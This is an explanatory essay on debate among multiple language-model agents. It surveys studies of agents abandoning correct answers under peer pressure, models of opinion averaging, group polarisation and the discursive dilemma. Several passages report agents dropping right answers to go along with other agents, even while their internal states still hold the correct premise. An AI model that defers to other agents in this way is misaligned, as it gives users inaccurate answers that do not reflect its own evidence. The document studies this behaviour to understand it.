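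Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. (On questions about capitals, three of the four models never gave in. The changes came from other types, such as the country of a person's birthplace.)

Ni and Zou read each agent's internal state as it began its second answer, using a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original middle step appeared among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. Among agents that gave in, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and only 3 for Llama.

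When Ni and Zou hid each agent's own earlier answer, which had still been in the prompt, agents that gave in still showed the middle step in all four models, by 25 to 43 points. So a model doesn't need its earlier answer to recover that step. It can work out the premise of the right answer from the question alone, even while stating the wrong answer.

Ni and Zou stress that this isn't the same as believing the right answer. Someone who defers to three colleagues can still remember their own reasoning. The best evidence that the premise remains usable is an exploratory test that pushed the model's internal state towards it. This brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when the push was towards an unrelated entity. It had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

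Hiding an agent's earlier answer also changed how often it gave in. The rate rose from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B and also rose for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, but it fell from 90% to 71% for Llama. Together with the relabelling result in the table, this suggests that an agent's own earlier text often keeps it from switching. A designer who removes that text to shorten the prompt could unintentionally make agents much more compliant.

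### Asch's experiments and two kinds of influence

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, but each participant sat with six to eight others who secretly worked for Asch. On certain trials, these others all named the same wrong line. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) report that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials. When they repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers.

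In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform to a group. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, they go along to be accepted or avoid conflict. Asch's result looks largely normative, because participants could see the lines for themselves.

If agents give way to please their peers (a normative reason), it should matter whether the wrong answer is attributed to anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, inserting six lines after each right answer that all asserted the same wrong one. The models gave up 66.5% of their right answers when the lines had no speaker, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the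 rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to an expert panel raised it to 79.4%.

Hu and Qu conclude that the influence is mostly informational, and the effect of the expert panel supports this. But when they told two of the models that the lines were an unrelated random string, which shouldn't count as evidence, the models still gave up 52% of their right answers. Part of the effect may be cruder than either kind of influence, with an answer becoming more likely simply because it appears in the prompt.

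Frontier models also seem to follow others mainly where they are already unsure. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on ten sentences, each missing a word. They first asked each model to fill each blank a hundred times. Then they gave it multiple-choice questions, with and without a report that other participants had all chosen a particular word.

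When ten participants favoured a word that the model sometimes produced on its own, its share of the model's choices rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words the model had never produced, the average rise was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero if it was far away. Asch's participants, by contrast, often went along with an answer they could see was wrong. But choosing a word for a sentence is partly a matter of taste, and nobody gave reasons, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence of how often the same models would abandon a correct proof.

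The best evidence for normative influence comes from Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They asked models to vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple, so there was no right answer to learn from the others. In four of six models, including GPT-4o, agents followed their peers more often when the prompt said that everyone would see their vote than when the ballot was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public vote, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count towards its performance review. Apparently, describing a social situation in the prompt can produce normative behaviour. Ordinary debate prompts don't mention performance reviews, so I expect normative influence to explain little of what happens in those debates.

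Rewards for accuracy are another way to tell the two apart. A reward should help people resist social pressure, but it gives them no new information about which answer is right. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier eyewitness experiment in which payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. When people can't tell which answer is right, having money at stake may give them more reason to trust the others.

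Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of every combination, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Across their experiments, agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and a right agent was most likely to switch when no peer agreed with it. The researchers suspected that the agents were trying to please one another, so they rewrote the prompt to promise a fixed payoff for each correct answer and told the agents to maximise it.

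The new prompt didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers lost, and in many cases the number rose. Wynn and colleagues found this counter-intuitive, but it makes sense if the agents were already trying to be right and took their peers' agreement as evidence. The promise of a payoff gave them no better way to check that evidence. A payoff described only in a prompt may also have little effect on a model, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparable one with people and real money.

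### When following the peers is reasonable

An agent can reason correctly and still give up a right answer. Take again three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time on a four-option question. One says A and the other two say B. On that information alone, B has a 76% chance of being right and A only 17%, so the first agent should switch. Switching will sometimes lose it a right answer, but will more often replace a wrong answer with the right one.

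The calculation depends on the peers being independent. If the second peer copies the first, A and B are equally likely, at 41% each, and the agent has no reason to change its answer. Agents in a debate rarely have information about how independent their peers are.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether agents follow right peers as readily as wrong ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers with a mixed group of peers and 62.9% when all six were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with a mixed group and only 51.5% when all six were right.

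The choice of baseline probably exaggerates this difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions and a neutral baseline, in which the model only double-checked its answer. With six named peers, losses rose from 10.3% to 66.8% and corrections rose by almost the same amount, from 7.6% to 63.4%.

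If agents follow right and wrong peers about equally, they do little to tell right answers from wrong ones when they switch. Debate then helps when the peers who disagree with an agent are right more often than the agent is. That is often true of a majority, which would explain why Batra and colleagues found small gains in accuracy alongside more consensus on wrong answers.

### Right answers lost with no peer to copy

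Copying a peer can't explain every case in which an agent gives up a right answer. Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate up to 400 facts without scripted peers. With Qwen3.6-27B, the group's most common answer was right 78% of the time after the first exchange, 30% after the second and 44% after the third. Of the 648 agents that were right after the first exchange, 414 switched to an answer that neither peer had just given, and only two adopted a peer's answer.

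Ni and Zou have no explanation for this. They checked for malformed answers using a rule they had fixed in advance, and did not attribute the drop to them. Some of the 414 may have returned to an answer from round 0, so they may not all be new answers, and they didn't necessarily agree with one another. But the right answer seems to have remained accessible inside the model, because when Ni and Zou picked each agent's answer from its internal state instead of its text, the group's accuracy stayed between 66% and 69%.

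## How averaging and shared priors lead to an answer nobody gave

The Qwen agents that switched from a right answer to one neither peer had just given can't simply have been copying the last round. When an agent reads its peers' responses, it may change how plausible it finds every option, including options nobody has named. A group can reach a new answer this way even if the agents only average their opinions.

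### When everyone's second choice wins

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's. If xᵢ(k) is the probability that agent i gives to some option after round k, then

xᵢ(k+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(k) + wᵢ₂x₂(k) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(k)

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Each weight wᵢⱼ measures how much agent i trusts agent j, and wᵢᵢ how much it trusts itself.

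Suppose three agents start with these probabilities, and the right answer is A:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Agent 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Agent 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In round 0 the agents answer A, B and C, and A is correct. If they weight everyone equally, after one exchange they all hold the opinions in the bottom row and answer D, a wrong answer that none of them gave in round 0. A plurality vote in round 0 would have been a three-way tie, and breaking it at random would have given a one in three chance of picking A.

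An agent that gives more weight to its own opinion still switches to D, but later. If each agent puts 90% of the weight on its own opinion and 5% on each peer's, agent 1's probability for A falls from 0.50 to 0.455, 0.417 and then 0.384, so it switches to D after the third exchange.

D is still a reasonable choice. Each agent rates D nearly as likely as its own favourite, and rates the other two agents' favourites very unlikely. If the agents' probabilities are any good, D is the best guess for the group. When D is right, the same arithmetic produces a correct answer that no round 0 vote could have found.

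This works only if the agents communicate their second choices. If they exchange only final answers and each treats its peers as certain, Agent 1 counts full support from them for B and for C, and none for A or D. Averaging then shrinks its own 0.50 for A and 0.40 for D in the same proportion, so D never overtakes A, and the agent either keeps A or switches to a peer's answer.

An agent could supply the missing information in its written reasoning by mentioning that D was a close call. But Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents gave fewer new answers when they could read each other's reasoning. If most new answers came from shared second choices, we would expect them to give more. So agents probably rarely reach new answers this way on multiple-choice questions, at least among copies of GPT-4o. The effect is clearer when a group averages numerical estimates, as with the Fermi questions.

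### The limits of averaging

In the example, D's probability never rises. It is 0.40 for every agent at the start and 0.40 at the end, and D wins because its rivals fall. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, or lower than the lowest. For every option and every round, therefore,

lowest xⱼ(0) ≤ xᵢ(k) ≤ highest xⱼ(0)

Mathematicians call the set of all weighted averages of the starting opinions their convex hull. DeGroot's agents can never leave it. For the same reason, they can't come to prefer D to A if every one of them started out preferring A to D. A group that begins unanimous on A stays there. (With equal weights the group's average opinion doesn't move at all, and Choi and colleagues prove something similar, on average, for their own model of debate.)

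In the 1990s the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed a version in which people stay attached to their first opinion:

xᵢ(k+1) = s × (DeGroot average) + (1 − s) × xᵢ(0)

Here s is the agent's susceptibility to influence, between 0 and 1. The bound still holds because the agent's first opinion is inside the range. However, disagreement can now last. In the example with equal weights, agent 1's probability for A settles at 0.50 − 0.30s, so it keeps A permanently if s is below one third. If s is above one third, all three agents end on D.

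### Hidden anchors

Language models don't always stay within the bound. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave three copies of a model a list of symptoms and asked each for the five most likely of 42 diseases, with a probability for each disease. The agents formed a ring, and each revised its answer five times after seeing its own previous answer and one neighbour's. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the right diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above any agent's starting estimate.

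To explain such runs, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion bᵢ that keeps pulling on its stated one:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)) + βᵢ (bᵢ − xᵢ(k))

The sum runs over the peers that agent i can see. The middle term moves the agent's opinion towards theirs with strength α, and the last term moves it towards the agent's anchor with strength βᵢ. Setting βᵢ to zero gives DeGroot's model, and setting the anchor to the agent's first opinion gives Friedkin and Johnsen's.

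An anchor in the wrong place can produce a new wrong answer. Suppose the three agents from the table all have an anchor of 0.90 on D, with β at 0.35, about the average strength that Pokharel and Dantu estimated. The peer term is zero because the agents already agree about D, but D's probability still rises from 0.40 to 0.58, 0.69 and 0.76 over three exchanges. A strong enough anchor could even overturn a unanimous first answer.

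That example is invented. Pokharel and Dantu measured rises only in the probability of the right answer. They note that an anchor pulls an agent towards its prior "whether or not that prior is correct", so their equation implies that the probability of a wrong answer can rise too, but they didn't report this as a finding.

They tested the equation on 90 runs, three for each combination of ten diseases and three AI models. For each combination, they fitted the equation to two runs and used it to predict how opinions changed from round to round in the third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the equation did no better than always guessing the average change, and a negative score means it did worse.

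| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs where the right answer rose more than 0.10 above the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

The hidden anchor clearly improves predictions for Llama. For Qwen, it predicts best on seven of the ten diseases but does no better on average, and for gpt-oss-20b it fails outright. The estimated pull is about equally strong in all three models, but the anchors are typically 0.33 outside the starting range for Llama and only 0.10 outside it for the other two.

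The escapes from the range are weaker evidence than they look, because Pokharel and Dantu count the highest probability that any agent reaches in any later round. Each run has eighteen probabilities for the right answer, three from round 0 and fifteen from later rounds. If all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would come from a later round 83% of the time. With a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models escape in about 75% of runs, which is roughly what noise alone might produce. Llama's 77% at the higher threshold is harder to explain as noise, though its probabilities also vary the most between rounds.

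Those swings often didn't lead to the right diagnosis. Llama groups favoured the right disease at the end of only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models. So in at least a third of Llama's runs, the right answer rose well above its starting range and the group still ended up wrong. Pokharel and Dantu don't say how many of the wrong diagnoses were new.

A reflection control, in which an agent reconsiders its answer alone, would have been a useful test. If the anchor affects agents regardless of their neighbours' answers, the lone agent should drift in the same direction. Without that comparison, the "anchor" may be little more than the answer a model usually gives when asked to think again. Pokharel and Dantu stress that they inferred the anchors from the agents' stated probabilities and didn't look for them inside the models.

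### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining independent evidence could also explain the rise from 0.60 to 0.93 without an anchor. Averaging is the wrong way to combine such evidence. If two people start with no view and each finds separate evidence that makes COVID 60% likely, each person's evidence gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these gives the correct combined odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%, which is higher than either person's 60%.

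If each agent treats the other's 69% as further independent evidence in the next round, they multiply again and reach 84%, and a third exchange takes them to 96%. They learn nothing new after the first exchange, because they are counting the same evidence again. Agents that did this could easily climb as far as the Llama agents did, but Pokharel and Dantu compared their model only with forms of averaging, not with this repeated counting.

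Multiplying the agents' probabilities also favors second choices more than averaging does. If the agents in the table began with no preference among the options and then found independent evidence, multiplying would be the correct way to combine it and would make D about 94% likely, compared with 40% under averaging.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, built multiplication into an early theory of debate. They assume that an agent first infers a concept behind the question, such as an interpretation of what it asks, and then writes an answer that fits. The probability of an answer is then proportional to a sum over all concepts θ of

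P(answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(peer 1's response | θ) × P(peer 2's response | θ) × …

The first three factors describe what the agent would say alone. Each peer response then multiplies the weight of the concepts that make that response likely. Suppose an agent finds the correct reading of a question twice as plausible as a mistaken one, and each of two peers writes a response that is three times as likely under the mistaken reading. The agent starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the correct reading and ends with odds of 9 to 2 against it.

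In this theory, the agents pass the concept to one another, so a new answer can emerge. If two peers misread a monthly rent as a weekly one and each makes a different arithmetic mistake, a third agent may adopt their reading, do the arithmetic correctly and get a wrong answer that no agent has given.

Estornell and Liu say that a model has a misconception about a concept when it rates one particular wrong concept as a better fit for more than half the questions that come from the right one. They prove that the final accuracy of a debate falls as more agents share the same misconception. The proof assumes that an agent with a misconception behaves like an ordinary agent whose prompt contains an extra message conveying the wrong idea, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Two further theorems concern what happens as the number of similar agents or responses grows without limit,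 so they have little bearing on groups of three.

Their experiments used GPT-3.5 and small Llama and Mistral models, all long outdated. Agents were more likely to give an answer when more of the eleven responses in their prompt contained it. Nonetheless, when six copies of a model debated for ten rounds, they beat the average single copy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. Shared misconceptions evidently didn't stop the copies from helping one another, although the experiments compared debate with a single agent, not with a vote.

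### A model's usual answer can be missing from round 0

A shared prior, meaning the answer a model leans towards before it sees the other agents' responses, is a puzzling explanation for new answers. If copies of a model all lean towards D, at least one of them should give D in round 0, so D won't be new.

A small group of agents can miss a model's most common answer by chance. Suppose a model answers D on 40% of attempts and A, B and C on 20% each. Three independent copies will all give an answer other than D 21.6% of the time, and five copies will do so 7.8% of the time. Each revision gives the agents another chance to produce D, and once one of them does, the others may follow. The answer is then new to the debate but not to the model, and asking the model twenty times at the start would almost certainly have found it more easily.

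Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups drift back to the answer their model tends to give in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit, in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, and 1,044 contested questions from the news. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5-Flash. Each agent received some of the facts about a case and was assigned a position, yes or no. The group then discussed the case for three rounds.

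The group's final majority matched the model's own direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could read whom. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that groups drift towards the model's prior, but it is fairly weak evidence. Random guessing would match a yes-or-no answer half the time. The model also gave its direct answer after reading the full background of the case, so a match could equally mean that the group pooled its facts and reached the conclusion they support. And because these groups started out divided on yes-or-no questions, none could end on an answer that no member had given.

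The loss of facts is better established. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 split each case into separate facts, mark the ones that mattered for the question, and check which of those appeared in any agent's text. Nearly all of them appeared before the discussion. After three rounds, GPT-4.1 groups had lost 54% to 73% of the important facts, and groups of the other two models had lost 22% to 38%.

The procedure is part of the reason. After the opening statement, an agent's prompt contains the question, its own last statement and the statements of the peers it can read, but not the original facts. The agent is told to keep as much detail as possible and to write one paragraph. Once no agent mentions a detail, it is lost for the rest of the discussion.

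In one of the Reddit cases, a woman has decided to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before their holiday. An agent's opening statement mentions that the couple have been together for over a year and that the passport expired in May 2018. Two exchanges later, the agent mentions neither detail and writes in general terms about balancing support with accountability.

Rewriting alone doesn't explain all of this. On the news questions, the share of important facts that GPT-4.1 agents kept fell by 19.2 percentage points in a reflection control, compared with 67.8 in full discussion. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but hardly changed how many facts they kept. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen did better, keeping 60% of the important facts on the news questions, but that is still a large loss.

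An agent that has lost the details of a case presumably has little but its general leanings to rely on, so it would be more likely to drift toward a prior. Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on dilemmas where human judges nearly all agreed and a single model with the full facts got the answer right. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. Using only cases the single model had already got right makes debate look worse than it is, because a group could only match the model or do worse. Still, 19.2% isn't a small failure rate for easy cases.

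### How a slight lean becomes unanimous

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model that physicists use for magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Each agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1, and m is the group's average score. Leaving out random fluctuations, the average after the next round is

m(t+1) = tanh[(λ × n × m(t) + g) / T]

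where n is the number of peers each agent sees, λ is its tendency to conform, g is the model's own leaning on the question, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged.

If g is zero, each round therefore multiplies a small lean by about λn/T, so the lean grows when λn/T is above 1 and dies away when it is below 1. With λn/T at 2, a 55–45 split in a large group becomes 60–40, then 69–31, 82–18, 93–7 and 97–3. With λn/T at 0.5, the group drifts back to an even split. In a group of three to ten agents, chance makes the threshold less sharp, so unanimity becomes gradually more common as conformity rises or temperature falls.

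Okawa tested this on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should arrange the catering. At low temperatures, a slight bias in the individual model was enough to bring groups of GPT-4.1 Nano or Llama-3.1-405B close to unanimity. Results were similar on two more realistic tasks. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, asked to invest $10,000, settled within a round or two on portfolios weighted towards the United States. Copies of GPT-3.5 acting as judges came to favour answers that GPT-3.5 had written.

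These results are hard to interpret, however, because T in the equation divides the model's own leaning g as well as the influence of its peers, so a low temperature strengthens both. At a temperature near zero, each copy gives its favourite answer almost every time, and the group is unanimous without anyone conforming. Okawa's estimates of λ from the debates about gender roles were negative for the GPT models, meaning that they tended to move away from their peers. Agents with a negative λ can't cross the threshold, so individual bias probably explains much of the agreement in the GPT groups. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 had positive values and fit the theory better.

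Mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 ended closer to an even split than single-model groups did. Their average scores ranged from −0.5 to 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for single-model groups. Okawa attributes this to differences in the agents' leanings and tendencies to conform, which keep them from all shifting at the same point.

In a divided group, this could produce a new answer only if there are more than two options and the model's leaning towards D outweighs the influence of peers split between A, B and C. But with a leaning that strong, at least one agent would normally have answered D in round 0, so such cases again depend on a small group in which, by chance, no agent started with the answer the model favours.

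### Group polarisation

Groups of people also move outside the range of their starting opinions. In what psychologists call group polarisation, discussion tends to leave a group with a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. For example, people who moderately favour gun control tend to favour it more strongly after talking to one another.

Mock juries offer the clearest comparison with a numerical debate. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, asked about 3,000 jury-eligible people to set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Each person recorded a judgement alone, then deliberated in one of just over 500 juries of about six people. The juries' awards were systematically higher than their median member's initial figure.

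*Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals*, an earlier working paper on the same juries, reports that in 21% of cases the jury's award was as high as or higher than the highest individual judgement. The paper's summary doesn't separate awards that equalled the highest judgement, which are still inside the range, from those that exceeded it. Any award above the range was a new answer in the sense used here, and no form of averaging could have produced it. There is no correct sum to show whether such awards were wrong, and the researchers concede that their data can't rule out that discussion improved the awards.

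*Deliberating About Dollars* attributes the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. This works rather like an anchor outside the range, since it pushes the group in one direction whatever figures its members started with. When the juries instead rated how severe the punishment should be on a fixed scale, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, which is the usual form of polarisation.

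A common explanation for polarisation is that a group with a shared leaning hears mostly arguments for one side. Copies of one language model seem especially prone to this, because they are likely to produce the same arguments and leave out the same objections. Withholding the arguments may not prevent polarisation, though. Schkade and colleagues cite earlier research by the psychologist David Myers in which people's views became more extreme after they saw others' views without discussing them.

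## How combining partial answers yields a conclusion nobody held

A group that settles a question one part at a time can abandon an answer that all its members gave at the start, even if no member changes its mind about anything. This can't happen if the agents only average their opinions.

Suppose three agents must decide whether to give a patient a drug. They should say yes only if the diagnosis is correct (p), the drug treats that disease (q), and the drug is safe to take with the patient's other medicines (r). They judge these premises as follows.

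| | p: right diagnosis | q: drug treats it | r: safe combination | Give the drug? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three agents rejects a different premise and therefore answers no. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so if the group votes on the premises and derives its answer from the results, it answers yes.

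Suppose that p and q are true and r is false, so the drug would be dangerous. All three agents start with the right answer, but the group ends on a wrong one. Agent 1 is right about everything. Agents 2 and 3 miss the danger and reach the right answer only because each also rejects a true premise.

A conclusion with no supporters requires at least three premises. If there are only two, the majorities that accept each premise must share at least one member, who accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion.

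The same thing can happen when a single premise is enough to establish the conclusion. Say three agents review a program and each finds a different bug. All three think the program is faulty, but if they vote on the bugs one by one, each bug loses two to one and the group approves the program.

### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars, beginning with Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in 1986, noticed this problem in courts. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one judge would hold the defendant liable.

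List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, argue that any group deciding connected questions faces the same difficulty, which they call the discursive dilemma. The group can't always follow its members' views on every question and also keep its own views consistent. One of their examples has the same votes as the table above. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they could bear the loss, yet all three oppose the purchase.

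They also prove that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Take a group of two or more members who judge at least the statements P, Q, "P and Q", and "not both P and Q". Each member's judgements are complete (for every statement, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts). No rule for combining them can guarantee group judgements with the same three properties while also meeting these conditions:

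- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' judgements of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The court example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, statements with the same number of supporters must get the same verdict. Two of the three judges support each of P (the contract was valid), Q (it was breached) and "not both P and Q", so the court must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, it has not accepted "not both P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". That implies P, which the court did not accept.

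A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. Voting only on the premises gives up systematicity, because the members' votes on the conclusion no longer count. Letting one member decide gives up anonymity. A debate comes close to this when its moderator writes the final answer based on its own judgement.

A group can also give up completeness by requiring larger majorities. If each of three premises needs more than two thirds of the votes to pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each premise that passes. When all three pass, the dissenters together can't make up the whole group, so at least one member accepts all three premises and therefore the conclusion. In a group of three, however, "more than two thirds" means unanimity, so the group will often reach no verdict.

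### A winning combination with no votes

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, describe a similar effect when people vote on several separate questions. The winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest voters chose, or even one that nobody chose.

In one of Brams and colleagues' examples, thirteen people elect a president, a senator and a representative. A Republican wins the presidency and Democrats win the other two offices, with all three races decided by seven votes to six. No voter chose that combination, although each of the other seven possible combinations had at least one voter.

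Real elections have come close to producing a combination of decisions that no voter chose. In 1990, Californians voted on three related environmental proposals, and fewer than 6% of sampled voters had chosen the combination that won, according to data cited in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002).

A result like this may be acceptable in an election, because a voter who got two winners out of three may be fairly content. But on a factual question, the winning combination may be false or even impossible. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, for instance, the roles that won their separate votes could have contradicted the clues when combined.

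### When to vote on premises and when on conclusions

Voting on the premises went wrong in the drug example, but it often does better than voting on the conclusion. Suppose three agents judge each of three premises independently and are right 70% of the time on each. The group's chance of reaching the right conclusion is then:

| The facts | Group votes on premises | Group votes on the conclusion |
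| --- | --- | --- |
| All three premises are true | 48% | 27% |
| Exactly one premise is false | 87% | 94% |

When all the premises are true, an agent accepts the conclusion only if it gets all three right, which happens 34% of the time. Voting on each premise separately lets the group correct its members' mistakes. When a premise is false, an agent can reject the conclusion for a bad reason and still be right, so voting on the conclusion does better. If these two situations are the only possibilities, voting on premises is better when the conclusion is true in more than about 26% of cases.

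The same assumptions give a rough idea of how often a group would do what the three agents did with the drug. When one premise is false, voting on the premises overturns a correct vote on the conclusion 7.4% of the time. In most of those cases, one agent had supported the wrong answer from the start. Voting on the premises overturns a unanimous correct vote only 0.8% of the time. When all three premises are true, it overturns a unanimous rejection of the conclusion 1.9% of the time, and the new answer is right. These figures come from invented accuracies, but they suggest that small groups rarely reach a new wrong answer this way and that they also reach some new right ones.

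In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion for questions with two premises. In a short version of the paper, they find that voting on the conclusion is more reliable when the group is small, its members aren't very accurate and the conclusion is usually false. In most other cases, voting on the premises is more reliable. It is also never worse if the aim is to be right for the right reasons, because whenever most members get every premise right, the majority vote on each premise is right too.

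List shows that in large groups, the difference between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion depends on whether members are right about each premise more often than a threshold, which is the kth root of 0.5 for k premises. The threshold is 71% for two premises, 79% for three and 93% for ten. If all the premises are true and members' accuracy is above 50% but below the threshold, a large group that votes on the premises is almost certain to be right, while one that votes on the conclusion is almost certain to be wrong. If any premise is false, both procedures are almost certain to be right.

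The three agents' mistake was to treat three probable premises as settled. If a premise is as likely to be true as false beforehand, a two-to-one vote for it by agents who are each right 70% of the time makes it 70% likely. The chance that three such premises are all true is 0.7³, or 34%, so the group can reasonably think each premise is probably true and still refuse to give the drug. If the agents' accuracy were above the 79% threshold, the same votes would make the conclusion more likely than not.

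All of this assumes that mistakes are independent. List notes that if a member who is right about one premise is always right about the others, the two procedures give the same result. Dependence between agents probably makes the drug case rarer too, because that case requires each agent to object to a different premise. Copies of one model, for instance, would more often all miss the same premise.

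The result can also depend on how finely the question is divided. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a group in which majorities reject A, B, C and D separately but accept "A or B" and "C or D". The group has to decide whether both combined statements hold. It answers no if it votes on the four parts and yes if it votes on the two combined statements. If a moderator lists the points to be settled in a debate, its choice of list could therefore decide the outcome.

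### Exchanging steps and merging drafts

Agents in a debate seldom vote on premises, but adopting one another's steps can have much the same effect. Suppose each of the three agents in the drug example gives way on the one premise where both peers disagree with it. All three then accept every premise and answer yes, so the transcript ends with a unanimous and consistent argument for the wrong answer.

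This is an inference from the theory, and no experiment has shown agents doing it. Many debates would end before it could happen, because the program stops when agents agree, and agents who all answer no already agree. Experiments that cover only disputed questions, such as Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o runs, also can't detect it.

A moderator that summarizes the debate could produce the same result without any agent changing its position. If it records what most agents accept, it will list p, q and r and omit the lone objection to each. Wan and colleagues found that discussion loses many of the facts that matter to a case, and an objection with only one supporter seems especially easy to lose.

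A model that merges drafts can check their steps instead of taking a majority vote. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system that, for one problem from the International Physics Olympiad, writes four solutions to each part and merges them in two rounds. The model is prompted to look for errors in two solutions and then construct a correct one. The rationale is that it is easier to tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than whether a single solution is wrong.

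Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Compute as Teacher*, compared merging answers with voting on them. A small model (Qwen 3 4B or Gemma 3 4B) wrote eight solutions to each of 500 competition maths problems, and the same model then merged them into one. The merged answer differed from the most common answer on 4.8% of problems for Qwen and 7.4% for Gemma. When the two differed, the merged answer was right 86.3% of the time for Qwen and 81.5% for Gemma.

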